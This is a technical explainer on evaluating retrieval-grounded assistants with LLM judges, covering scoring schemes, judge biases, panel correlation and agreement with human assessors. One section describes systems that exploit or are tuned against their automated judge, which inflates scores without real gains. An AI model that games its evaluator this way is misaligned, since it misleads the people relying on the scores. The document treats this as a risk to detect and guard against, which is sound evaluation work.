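*Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot that tested several simple judges on 2025 answers from three tracks. On the track for assistants that help readers assess news articles, a formula based mostly on keywords and length matched the official ranking better than either LLM judge did (Kendall's tau of 0.53, against 0.40 and 0.43). The LLM judges did better on the other two tracks.

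NIST's *Call for Track Proposals for TREC 2027* describes automatic assessment as a research topic and not yet accepted practice. Anyone who proposes an automated measure must explain how they will validate it, and matching the rankings from past years is not enough.

### What the judge grades against

A judge can compare the answer with a reference answer, with the retrieved documents or with neither.

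*LiteRAG* (2026) gives the prompt for a judge that uses reference answers. The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the assistant's answer, and rates correctness, completeness and relevance from 0 to 1. With the reference, the judge can catch an answer that faithfully repeats an outdated document. But someone has to write the reference answers and keep them current, and an assistant that finds something the reference omits may lose marks for it.

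The main judge in *The RAT* (2026) receives the question, the documents and the answer. It replies "yes" only if the answer covers all aspects of the question and gives only correct information from the documents. Because nobody has to write reference answers, a team can run such a judge on recent user questions. The judge will miss errors in the documents. If each assistant searches for its own documents, the judge also checks their answers against different sources. One assistant may find last year's policy and the other this year's, and both answers will pass.

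Checking against documents also does little to reveal omissions. *Too Many Questions* (Dietz, Farzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that these methods check what an answer contains but not what it should contain, so a mediocre answer and an excellent one can both pass.

A judge given neither a reference nor documents can rely only on what the model learned in training. It can check whether an answer addresses the question, but not whether a particular company lets its staff carry over five vacation days or ten, so a fluent wrong answer is likely to pass. This may matter less on public topics. Dietz and colleagues had a model write nuggets from the question alone, and the resulting rankings were surprisingly good on two of three TREC tracks. The researchers suggest that the questions may have been too easy to need retrieval. This method would probably fail on a company's internal documents.

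Even with good references, a judge that grades only correctness rewards guessing. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compared commercial products that were similarly accurate on the questions they attempted, but some declined to answer about fifty times as often as others. A buyer who looked only at conventional accuracy would have chosen the product with the most ungrounded answers. The remedy is to include some questions the collection can't answer and have the judge label refusals separately from wrong answers.

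### Scoring one short answer

Suppose an employee asks whether unused vacation days carry over into next year. The assistant replies in four sentences, three of which cite a passage from the staff handbook.

| Sentence in the answer | What the cited passage says | Support |
|---|---|---|
| You can carry over up to five days. | Staff may carry over five days. | Full (1) |
| You must use them by March 31, or the company will pay you for them. | Days not used by March 31 lapse. | Partial (0.5) |
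| Your manager has to approve the request. | No citation | None (0) |
| Part-time staff can carry over fewer days. | Nothing about part-time staff | None (0) |

TREC's weighted precision averages these grades over the citations, and its weighted recall averages them over the sentences:

weighted precision = (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.50

weighted recall = (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.375

If the assistant dropped the citation from its last sentence, precision would rise to 0.75 and recall would stay the same, though the answer would be no better. Removing the whole sentence would raise precision to 0.75 and recall to 0.50. A team that reports only precision therefore rewards an assistant for leaving doubtful statements uncited.

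Other definitions give different scores. RAGAS splits an answer into statements before checking them. The second sentence then becomes a supported statement about the deadline and an unsupported one about payment, so two of five statements pass, for a score of 0.40. One of Farzi and colleagues' judges applies a yes-or-no test to each citation and leaves out sentences that have none. If the result for the second sentence is no, the score is one out of three, or 0.33.

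To measure completeness, AutoNuggetizer works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the passages relevant to the question and builds a list of up to 30 facts, each 1 to 12 words long, revising the list as it goes.
2. It labels each fact "vital" or "okay".
3. The program keeps the 20 most important facts.
4. For each answer, GPT-4o receives up to ten nuggets at a time and marks whether the answer contains each one fully, partly or not at all.

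The vacation question might have these nuggets:

| Nugget | Importance | In the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can carry over five days | Vital | Fully |
| Carried-over days lapse after March 31 | Vital | Partly |
| Staff must apply by December 15 | Vital | No |
| A manager must approve the request | Okay | Fully |

TREC's main score counts only vital nuggets that the answer contains in full, so this answer scores 1/3. Counting all four nuggets would give 2/4, and giving half credit for the partial match would raise the vital score to 1/2.

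The two methods catch different faults. The sentence about the manager gets credit for a nugget but has no support. The false promise of payment lowers the support score by half a point, but ten more false promises would not lower the nugget score. *Crucible @ Rag4Reports* (Dietz and Yang) describes a system that copied sentences straight from its sources. It scored 0.965 for support but covered only 0.470 of the nuggets. Another entry in the same competition scored 0.934 for support and 0.149 for nuggets, so grading on support alone would have made the two look almost equal.

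Nugget scoring also favours long answers, because each extra sentence is another chance to include a nugget. TREC limits this by capping answers at 400 words. A team comparing assistants whose answers differ in length could set a similar cap or also report nuggets per sentence.

### A pass mark, a scale or a checklist

A pass-or-fail grade is the easiest to check against human grades, since the team can calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity directly. But it treats a missing detail and a dangerous error alike, unless the prompt specifies which faults are serious enough to fail an answer.

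A scale could record that difference, but Dietz and colleagues note that absolute scales are hard to calibrate and tend to give tightly clustered scores. If nearly every answer gets a 4 out of 5, the scores do little to separate A from B. The order in which the prompt lists the possible scores may also affect the grade. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests for this by asking for the same grade several times, with the options arranged so that each score appears equally often in each position.

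A checklist replaces one broad judgment with several narrow ones and shows which facts an assistant missed. It takes more preparation, and a generic list is of little use because a nugget that both assistants cover contributes nothing to their paired difference. Dietz and colleagues show a model pairs of answers in which one beat the other, and ask which questions the winner answered much better. They keep at most 20 of these questions per topic. Choosing nuggets this way helps with ranking but probably exaggerates the size of the lead, much as grading only the questions on which A and B differ would.

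The form of the grade also affects whether a judge looks strict or lenient. Dietz and colleagues describe LLM judges as more lenient than people, while Pradeep and colleagues found GPT-4o stricter. The results below use the same answers and nuggets for 36 questions.

| | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 35.6% | 27.2% |
| Partial support | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| No support | 57.9% | 54.1% |

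If only full support counts, GPT-4o's pass rate for nuggets is eight percentage points lower than the assessors'. If partial support also counts, GPT-4o is slightly more lenient than they are, passing 45.9% of nuggets compared with their 42.2%. Much of the disagreement is about what "partial" means, which a few graded examples in the prompt might settle.

These figures are for finding stated facts in an answer, which is easier than deciding whether the answer is true. A judge is likely to be more lenient on correctness when it has no reference, and this leniency distorts the comparison most when one assistant's mistakes are more plausible than the other's.

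Despite these problems, automated nugget scores rank whole systems much as human judgments do, and so did GPT-4o's support grades. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) cites tau values of 0.73 to 0.90 between the automated nugget rankings and the human ones.

### One answer at a time or two side by side

The main argument for side-by-side comparison is that a judge may be able to pick the better of two answers that it would grade the same separately. But the comparison gives only a preference, and the preferred answer may still be wrong. Comparing every pair among ten assistants also takes 45 comparisons per question, and an eleventh assistant would add ten more. Separate grading needs only one call per answer, and the team can reuse the old grades when it adds an assistant.

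Side-by-side judging also introduces order effects. Norman and colleagues showed pairs of MT-Bench answers to 21 judges in both orders and measured how far one position's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. If assistants A and B were equally good but A always appeared in the position Qwen 3 8B favours, then, ignoring ties, A would win about 69% of the comparisons and B 31%, a false lead of 38 points.

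A judge can have little average bias toward either position and still change many of its verdicts when the answers swap places, because changes in opposite directions cancel. Norman and colleagues report how often this swap reversed the verdicts of 16 judges. The median was 9% of pairs on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o-mini reversed 13% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 38% on JudgeBench.

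A judge's position bias evidently depends on the prompt and the material as much as on the model, so a team cannot look it up in a published table and correct for it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model mostly favoured the second when comparing text summaries. Of the 329 comparisons in which its verdict depended on the order, it chose the second summary both times in 273 and the first both times in 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second in 794 of 908 such cases and the first in one, although its bias on MT-Bench was 4.1 points.

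Order effects are strongest when the answers are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). The answers usually are close when a team is choosing between two finalists. Ignoring a strong order effect can also make a useful judge appear unable to detect differences in quality. In a calculation in *OSCAR* (2026), ignoring a large order effect reduced the estimate of a judge's response to quality differences from its true value of 1 to 0.08.

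The standard way to correct for the order effect is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Any other result is a tie. For two assistants and 40 questions, this takes 80 calls, the same number as grading each answer separately. Running each comparison once, in random order, halves the number of calls and keeps the order effect from favoring either assistant on average, but the effect then adds noise to every comparison.

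Judges' preference for longer answers seems to have become a smaller problem. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, whereas they report that studies from around 2023 found much larger effects. The new figures are surprisingly low, because longer answers are often better, so even a fair judge would favour them a little. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically move a correlation by about 0.02. They used only one prompt and warn against generalising. A team can run its own test by adding a redundant sentence to 20 or 30 answers and checking whether their grades rise.

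### Which model, and how many

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes research indicating that a judge's preference for answers from its own model family may be part of a broader preference for text it can easily predict. If so, a judge could favour any assistant that writes in a familiar style, including one built on a related model.

The size of this effect on retrieval-grounded assistants is less clear than that of order effects. Farzi and colleagues' results are weak evidence that model family matters, though for judges and not for assistants. They ran the same judge on a Llama model and on a Qwen model. The Qwen version matched the official ranking slightly better on the RAG track (tau of 0.51 against 0.49). The Llama version matched it better on RAGTIME (0.54 against 0.47), where another Llama model had produced the official scores. The differences are small, but two judges from one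 family may agree partly because they make the same mistakes.

The safest choice is a judge from a family that neither assistant uses. If that isn't possible, the team can run one judge from A's family and one from B's. A lead that holds under both is unlikely to come from self-preference. *OSCAR* estimates separate effects of order, length and family for each judge.

A judge that does well on one type of task may do badly on another. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with human preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, which measures whether the judge can spot the correct answer. The JudgeBench result is more relevant to grading correctness.

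The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same answers. At temperature zero, the judges' test–retest reliability averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, where 1 would mean identical verdicts every time. Earlier studies that Norman and colleagues cite found that judges repeated their verdict over 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Averaging repeated verdicts reduces this noise but not the bias. Qwen 3 8B made the same mistakes each time, so its reliability was 0.992 even though it had the largest order effect of any judge.

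Providers sometimes update a model without announcing it. A team that compares this month's assistant with last month's should therefore have the judge grade both sets of answers again on the same day.

In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew panels of judges from a pool of ten models to grade summaries and retrieval-grounded answers. Agreement with people improved up to about five to eight judges, then fell slightly. Their method picks the judges for each answer by predicting which ones will be reliable, and it needs human grades to learn to predict this.

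Larger panels gain so little because the judges make many of the same errors. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. The formula has the same form as the one for questions that share a document. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges saw a contradiction that wasn't there.

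When judges' errors have a correlation of 0.39, three judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.6 (1/0.39). *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a weaker correlation, at which ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Mixing model families, prompt styles or training runs did not remove the shared errors. Diversity does help somewhat, since two Qwen judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

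Two or three judges from different families therefore provide much of the benefit of a panel, and comparing their results shows whether the lead depends on the choice of judge. Ten judges agreeing that A's answer is correct is much weaker evidence than ten independent opinions.

A panel of models may be more useful for writing nuggets than for grading, because one model can supply a fact that the others missed. Upadhyay and colleagues describe how, for TREC 2025, several models from different developers each proposed nuggets, and GPT-4.1 merged the lists and removed duplicates.

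### When the assistant was tuned on its own judge

Suppose A's developers used an LLM judge to decide which changes to keep. Some changes made the answers better, while others only exploited the judge's mistakes. If the same judge then compares A with B, which another company built, A has an unfair advantage. This problem, called circularity, can arise without any intention to cheat. The developers may even have built a similar judge into A to check each answer before the user sees it.

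Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how far such an advantage can go in *Insider Knowledge*. They took a system that writes reports with citations and gradually gave it more knowledge of how an automated judge would score its reports. Once the system had both the judge's prompts and the nuggets, which human assessors had written without help from a language model, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on every measure.

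The researchers do not consider these scores real achievements. When they read one of the reports beside an ordinary version, they disagreed about which contained more relevant facts, although one of them found the new citations more trustworthy. They also warn that this can happen without anyone leaking the nuggets, because many assistants now plan an answer by listing the facts it should contain. Such a list can overlap heavily with the judge's, especially if language models wrote both.

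Results from TREC 2025 also suggest this. In a track with an automated judge, adding the judge's own citation test to the system raised its support score from 0.83 to 0.99, and every version with the test scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In another track, where people graded the citations, versions of the system scored from 0.59 to 0.80. The tracks differed in other ways, so circularity does not explain the whole gap. Still, the human grades separated the versions and the automated scores no longer did.

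A judge that once agreed well with people can therefore stop doing so when assistants start to use it. Dietz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an LLM judge's rankings of ordinary search systems had a tau of 0.89 with human rankings. The tau fell to 0.63 once the systems used LLM judges themselves, and to 0.38 among the top ten.

The team should therefore keep the final questions and their nuggets away from anyone who works on the assistant. For the final comparison, it should also use a judge from a different model family, with a different prompt, than the one that guided development. This reduces the advantage but doesn't remove it, because judges from different families still share some errors. Dietz and Yang advise competition organisers to keep people involved and to avoid relying on any single automatically generated list of nuggets. A team with a small budget can do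 this by having a person grade a random sample of both assistants' answers and checking whether A's lead is about as large as it was under the judge.

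## Checking the judge against people: what agreement studies found

To find out whether assistant A's lead under an LLM judge is real, a team needs people to grade some of the same answers. Several groups have compared LLM and human grades for retrieval-grounded assistants. The judges' grades often differed from people's on individual answers, but they ranked the systems in nearly the same order. Researchers disagree about whether similar rankings are enough to justify doing without human graders.

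### Running the check

The team should draw questions at random and have two people grade both assistants' answers, which makes 200 answers for 100 questions. The graders should use the judge's rubric, without seeing each other's marks or the judge's.

This gives three pairs of graders to compare: the judge with each person, and the two people with each other. For each pair, the team should report percent agreement, kappa and a table of the grades each grader gave, which shows whether the judge is lenient or strict.

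Percent agreement can be misleading on its own. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* describes an automated judge for DRAGUN, a 2025 TREC track on reports that help readers assess news articles. For each fact a report should contain, the judge marks whether the report supports it, partly supports it, contradicts it or leaves it out. Its marks matched the human assessors' 86.7% of the time. But the assessors marked 86.4% of the facts as left out, so a program that always gave that mark would have agreed with them about as often. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.50 for the judge and would be 0 for that program.

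The paper also reports Gwet's AC1, another measure of agreement, because kappa tends to be low when one grade dominates. The judge's AC1 was 0.85. The program that always gave the same mark would get about 0.86 by the same formula, so AC1 doesn't distinguish the judge from that program here.

A precise estimate of kappa also requires a fairly large sample. The two graders in the running example had a kappa of 0.47. If they had marked 200 answers, the 95% interval would be roughly plus or minus 0.15. With 50 answers, it would be plus or minus 0.30.

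The team can compare the judge's agreement with each person to the agreement between the two people. If each person independently marks 10% of answers wrongly, they will agree on 82%. A judge that makes independent errors at the same rate will also agree with each of them on 82%, and a perfect judge will agree with each on 90%. A judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other. But if the judge and both people accept the same fluent wrong answers, all three agreement figures will overstate their accuracy.

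### GPT-4o and the TREC assessors

The study of support at TREC 2024 is one of the largest of these comparisons. Thakur and colleagues collected 10,907 human labels on 45 submissions and 36 topics from recent Bing searches. The assessors and GPT-4o used the same three grades of support.

On 22 of the topics, the assessors worked from scratch and labelled 6,742 pairs. The published totals and percentages are enough to reconstruct how the labels compared:

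| Assessor's label | GPT-4o: none | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 15.1% | 5.9% | 34.7% |
| Partial | 2.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% | 24.5% |
| Full | 1.5% | 8.9% | 30.4% | 40.8% |
| Total | 18.0% | 35.9% | 46.1% | 100% |

The labels match on 56.0% of pairs (13.7 + 11.9 + 30.4). Chance agreement is about 0.34 (0.347 × 0.180 + 0.245 × 0.359 + 0.408 × 0.461), so kappa is about 0.33, from (0.56 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34). Most disagreements are by one grade, and giving those half credit raises kappa to about 0.43.

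GPT-4o graded more generously than the human assessors, giving the higher label in 70% of the disagreements and an average support grade of 0.64, against their 0.53. Thakur and colleagues found that it sometimes chose "partial" when a passage was on the same theme as the sentence but supported none of it. It also tended to overlook the end of a sentence and mark the whole sentence as fully supported. The assessors instead missed supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage.

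If a team counts only full support as a pass and treats the assessors as correct, GPT-4o's sensitivity is 30.4/40.8, or 75%, and its specificity is 73%. Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is then 0.48, so a ten-point lead in pass rate would appear as about five points.

But the assessors were sometimes wrong, and it is unclear how good a kappa of 0.33 is for this task. No second assessor labelled a random sample of the same pairs, so the study doesn't show how well two assessors would have agreed.

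### When graders see the judge's label

On the other 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. Exact agreement rose to 72%, and kappa, calculated the same way, was 0.57.

The increase may be due to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggestion already seen. The share of disagreements fell from 44% to 28%, so if the two sets of topics were equally hard, showing the label turned more than a third of the disagreements into agreements. But the topics were different, and the 14 may have been easier. The label may also have helped some assessors notice text they would otherwise have missed. The 72% is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o grades as people do.

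Anchoring may also have affected the AutoNuggetizer study. Pradeep and colleagues compared fully automatic rankings with two kinds of human evaluation. On 36 topics, assessors edited GPT-4o's draft nuggets and matched them to the answers by hand, and tau was 0.89. On 20 other topics, assessors wrote the nuggets themselves, and tau was 0.73. Having fewer topics explains part of the drop, because tau was 0.83 on a subset of 20 topics with edited nuggets. They suggest that the drafts may also have anchored the assessors, making their nuggets more like the model's.

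The simplest precaution is to hide the judge's labels from the human graders. If a team wants to show the labels to save time, it can show them on a random half of the answers and compare how often the graders agree with the judge in each half. It can also plant a few wrong labels to see how often the graders accept them.

### Who was right when they disagreed

Thakur and colleagues had another person regrade 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor had disagreed, about 15 from each topic. This person agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the assessor.

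| | Matched GPT-4o | Matched the assessor | Matched neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor worked from scratch | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| Assessor saw GPT-4o's label | 52% | 37% | 11% |

In the second row, the assessors had seen GPT-4o's label and rejected it, but the third person still preferred it. If the assessors had mainly been correcting clear mistakes, the third person should usually have agreed with them.

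The paper takes these results as a sign that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative to people. The results do show that the assessors' labels are a poor gold standard, but they can't show how accurate either grader is overall, because the sample contains only pairs on which the assessors and GPT-4o disagreed. It leaves out every pair on which both made the same mistake, and it makes the assessors look worse than they were. On the from-scratch topics, kappa between the third person and the assessors was −0.03, which would be terrible on a random sample. But the assessors and GPT-4o gave the same label to 56% of all pairs, and the third person would probably have accepted most of those labels. If that person accepted 80% of them, they would agree with GPT-4o on about 67% of all pairs and with the assessors on about 58%.

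Leniency could explain some of that difference. The third person marked half of the disputed pairs as fully supported, while the assessors had marked 47% as having no support. Since GPT-4o usually gave the higher label, a lenient reader would agree with GPT-4o more often, even if they read no more carefully than the assessors. A stricter or more lenient person might have given a different result.

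Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model, regraded the same pairs and agreed with GPT-4o over the assessors even more strongly. Its kappa on the from-scratch topics was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. This adds little evidence that GPT-4o's grades were right, because language models tend to make the same mistakes.

### Judges that agree with people as well as people do

Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, measured how well human graders agree with each other, which the TREC study did not. Three annotators graded each of 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with a reference answer. The questions came from six datasets, including technical support and corporate documents. Agreement among all three annotators was 0.79 on two standard measures, and kappa between pairs averaged 0.80.

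The researchers tested 54 models as judges. In the first stage, 36 passed by reaching a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. The second stage compared each judge's kappa with the human one:

z = (judge's average kappa with the annotators − average kappa between annotators) / standard deviation of the annotators' kappas

Twenty-three judges had a z between −1 and 1 and were classed as human-like, while four scored above 1 and were classed as "super-consistent". The best judge, Mixtral 8x22B, had a kappa of 0.813, slightly above the average between people. Han and colleagues note that such a judge may be more reliable than a person, or may be missing subtleties that people reasonably disagree about. The difference is also small enough to be due to chance.

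One weakness of the z-test is that three annotators make only three pairs, so the standard deviation is a rough estimate. If the annotators' kappas are close together, a judge can fail over a small shortfall. Another weakness is that the human average depends on which judge is in the group. A judge with a kappa of 0.780 was almost exactly typical, and the lowest kappa that passed was 0.753.

The results show that a newer or better-known model isn't necessarily a better judge. GPT-4o and GPT-5 Chat failed, with kappas of 0.728 and 0.720, while the older Llama 3 70B reached 0.811.

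These kappas are much higher than GPT-4o's 0.33 at TREC, probably largely because comparing a short answer with a reference is easier than deciding how much of a sentence a passage supports. The annotators also had relevant expertise and had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot. A team whose judge works without reference answers shouldn't expect the same agreement.

Han and colleagues argue that correlation isn't enough to validate a judge. In their example, a judge that scores every answer 0.3 too low has a correlation of 0.95 with people but a kappa of only 0.45. But as with a strict human grader, much of that harshness would cancel out in a comparison of A with B.

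Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) found even higher agreement in *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos*, which tested assistants that answer questions about videos over an hour long. Annotators upheld 99.0% of the judge's pass-or-fail decisions. This is encouraging, but the methods in the main comparison answered only 11% to 37% of the questions correctly, so a judge that marked every answer wrong would have been right at least 63% of the time. And if the annotators saw each decision before reviewing it, as "upheld" suggests, that could have swayed them toward agreeing and raised the figure.

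### Why rankings agree better than single grades

The TREC studies report both kinds of agreement, and rankings come out well ahead of single grades.

| What the judge graded | Same grade as people | Kappa | Tau between rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support, TREC 2024, from scratch | 56% | 0.33 | Above 0.79 |
| Support, TREC 2024, label shown | 72% | 0.57 | Above 0.79 |
| Questions a reader should ask, DRAGUN | 82% | 0.47 | 0.68 |
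| Facts in reports, DRAGUN | 87% | 0.50 | 0.87 |

Averaging is the main reason GPT-4o and the assessors ranked the systems similarly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference between GPT-4o's support grade and the assessor's had a standard deviation of 0.39, so a single grade is a poor guide to what an assessor would decide. But each system had about 150 graded sentences, and if the differences are independent, averaging them reduces the standard deviation to 0.39/√150, or about 0.03. The systems' average scores ran from about 0.1 to 0.8, so errors of this size rarely change the order of two systems unless their scores are close. GPT-4o also tended to give higher grades than the assessors, but this had little effect on the ranking because it raised most systems' scores.

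Pradeep and colleagues found that automatic and human rankings of the systems agreed more closely when they averaged each system's scores over all the topics before ranking. Tau was then between 0.73 and 0.90, compared with an average of between 0.36 and 0.54 when they ranked the systems on one topic at a time. They conclude that the automatic method is inadequate for finding out what went wrong with an individual answer.

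Agreement on single topics improved when assessors edited the nuggets and GPT-4o only matched them to answers, with the average tau per topic on the main score rising from 0.49 to 0.66. Editing nuggets may be a good use of limited human time, since a team writes its nuggets once but has to match them to every new answer.

Tau may be lower for questions in DRAGUN partly because the assessors didn't have time to check every question the systems submitted. For each question on their own list, they looked at no more than two of the ten questions a system submitted, and the rest got no credit. The judge checked all ten, so it could give credit for matches the assessors had not looked at.

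At TREC 2025, the difference between agreement on single grades and agreement on rankings was even larger. Upadhyay and colleagues report that the best automated judge of document relevance matched the assessors' grade on a five-point scale only 34% of the time (kappa 0.21). Yet when a group of models graded the documents, the resulting ranking of 46 sets of search results was close to the ranking from the assessors' grades. Both rankings had the same two sets at the top and the same four at the bottom.

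Completeness scores followed the same pattern. For 20 systems and 22 questions, people edited the nuggets and matched them to the answers by hand. The published scores give a tau of about 0.84 between the system ranking based on this manual matching and the one based on GPT-4.1's matching. When models also wrote the nuggets and chose the relevant documents, tau was about 0.82.

The scores were less stable. All 20 systems scored higher when GPT-4.1 did the matching, averaging 34% instead of 25%. A year earlier, GPT-4o had been stricter than people at the same task. A team that changes its judge therefore can't compare new scores with old ones, even if both judges rank systems well.

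### Two close rivals

A high tau over a large field is weak evidence of how well a judge ranks two close finalists, as Thakur and colleagues' published scores show. This comparison excludes one submission because its human and GPT-4o scores cover very different numbers of sentences. The other 44 make 946 pairs, and the assessors' weighted precision scores differed by less than five points in 145 of them.

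| Gap in the assessors' scores | Pairs | Same order under GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Five points or more | 801 | 99% |
| Less than five points | 145 | 67% |

A judge that ranked the close pairs by coin toss would get 50% of them right. If it ranked every other pair correctly, its tau would still be about 0.85.

The assessors' order isn't certain for close pairs either, since another assessor might have reversed some of them. GPT-4o may have been right about some of the pairs on which it disagreed with them, but a team can't tell which from tau.

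Even a moderate gap between two systems can reverse when GPT-4o grades instead of people. One research group entered two versions of a system that refines its facts step by step. On the from-scratch topics, the assessors scored the first version higher, 0.777 to 0.709, while GPT-4o scored the second higher, 0.861 to 0.846. If the group had used GPT-4o to choose between them, it would have kept the version that people scored nearly seven points lower.

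A bigger reversal occurred in 2025, when an open-weight OpenAI model, GPT-OSS 120B, judged support on 17 questions.

| Entry | Assessors' score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| rag25_qwen3_20_ag | 0.511 | 0.568 |
| hltcoe-gpt5.searcher | 0.412 | 0.680 |

The assessors put the first entry ahead by ten points, while the judge put the second ahead by eleven. The choice of questions can't explain this 21-point swing, because both graded the same answers. Independent grading errors are also unlikely to explain it. They would typically move the gap by about four points if each entry had about 200 graded sentences and the differences between the judge's and assessors' grades were as scattered as GPT-4o's in 2024. The judge or the assessors probably treated the two entries differently, perhaps because of their writing or citation styles. More questions wouldn't have removed that bias.

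### The dispute over replacing assessors

The case for replacing human assessors with language model judges comes largely from a group at the University of Waterloo that includes Thakur, Pradeep and Upadhyay. Ian Soboroff of NIST argues against this in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), as do Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz in *LLM-Based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (2024). Both papers are about grading documents for relevance, but their main arguments also apply to grading answers.

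The Waterloo group's best argument for language-model judges is that they make large evaluations possible and still rank systems in mostly the same order as people do. In 2024, AutoNuggetizer covered all 301 topics, while human assessors had time for only 56. Using the larger set cuts the random error from the choice of topics by more than half. Human grades also contain mistakes, as the regrading of disagreements showed.

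Soboroff's main objection is that a judge limits what an evaluation can recognise as correct. If a judge relies on its own knowledge and is wrong about 10% of questions, an assistant that always agrees with the judge scores 100%, while one that is always right scores 90%, because the judge rejects its correct answers to those questions. This matters most for measuring progress at the frontier, where new assistants may be better than the model that grades them.

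One reply to this objection is that human assessors also set a ceiling, and leading search systems had already reached it in Parry and colleagues' experiment. A judge with a good reference answer also needs much less knowledge than one that must work out the answer itself. The objection is therefore weaker for a company that grades against its own verified answers than for a public benchmark that relies on a model to determine what is true.

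Clarke and Dietz argue that agreement on past systems doesn't guarantee agreement on future ones, because developers will start to optimise for the judge. To demonstrate this, they entered a system in TREC 2024 that was designed to exploit the automatic grading. They also question whether a high correlation across all systems is enough evidence that the judge ranks the best ones correctly. In the experiment described in the previous section, tau among the top ten was only 0.38 once systems used LLM judges themselves.

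The 2024 support scores are more favourable to the Waterloo group on this point. For the ten systems that the assessors scored highest, tau between the assessors' ranking and GPT-4o's was 0.82. But those systems' scores were spread over 15 points, and the track was new, so developers had had little chance to tune their systems to its judge. The result doesn't show what happens once they do.

The precautions in the previous section, such as keeping the nuggets secret, reduce that risk. But people still have to check that the judge works, which is close to what the critics want.

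In practice, the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Soboroff co-authored the conference versions of both the support study and the AutoNuggetizer study. Clarke, who also works at Waterloo, helped build the DRAGUN judge. That judge grades new systems against questions and answers that people wrote, so people still decide what a good report should contain.

The evidence supports using a language model judge to screen many assistants or to catch a big drop in quality during development, but not relying on one alone to choose between two top assistants that score a few points apart or to decide what counts as a correct answer.

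### Tests before replacing a grader

A team can test whether its own judge is good enough to replace one of two human graders by having all three mark the same answers pass or fail. Whenever they disagree, one of the three is the odd one out. If the judge is the odd one out on no more than a third of these disputed answers, it agrees with the two people, on average, at least as well as they agree with each other.

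Suppose the judge and two people mark the same 200 answers and disagree on 50. The judge is the odd one out on 20 of those (40%), and each person on 15. The 95% interval for the judge's share is about 26% to 54%, so the judge could be as good as a person, or it could be the odd one out in more than half of the disagreements. The team should decide before grading how large a share it would accept, then collect enough answers to rule out a larger one.

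A judge can pass this test and still favour one assistant, so the team should also compare A's lead under the judge with its lead under people on the same answers. For each question, the team subtracts the people's paired difference from the judge's. The average of the results estimates how much more the judge favours A than people do. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions.

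This test takes more grading than most teams expect. If the judge and a single human grader disagree on 20% of answers, and the disagreements are independent and equally likely in either direction, the standard error is √(0.4/n). With 100 questions, the 95% interval is plus or minus 12 points, so the test would miss a bias large enough to create A's ten-point lead. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus five points takes about 600 questions. With that many human grades, the team could compare A and B without the judge.

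The judge also needs a test on bad answers that have been made to look better. The team can take 20 or 30 bad answers and add confident wording, irrelevant citations or a list of facts copied from the documents. If the judge starts passing them, its agreement with human graders on ordinary answers won't last once developers start tuning their assistants against it. The team should repeat all of these tests whenever it changes the judge's model or prompt, and after any major change to the assistants.

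## Correcting judge scores with a human-labelled sample

A judge can agree with people on most answers and still pick the wrong assistant. Suppose assistant A is correct 75% of the time and assistant B 65%. The judge passes 95% of correct answers from either assistant. It fails 70% of A's wrong answers but only 40% of B's, perhaps because B's wrong answers sound more plausible.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
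| True rate | 75% | 65% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Judge's score | 78.75% | 82.75% |
| Judge's marks that are correct | 88.75% | 75.75% |

B now leads by four points. The judge is right on about 82% of all the answers, and its kappa is 0.53, higher than the 0.47 between the two people who graded A's answers in the running example. A team that checked only agreement would probably trust this judge, and using it to grade more answers would make B's false lead look more certain.

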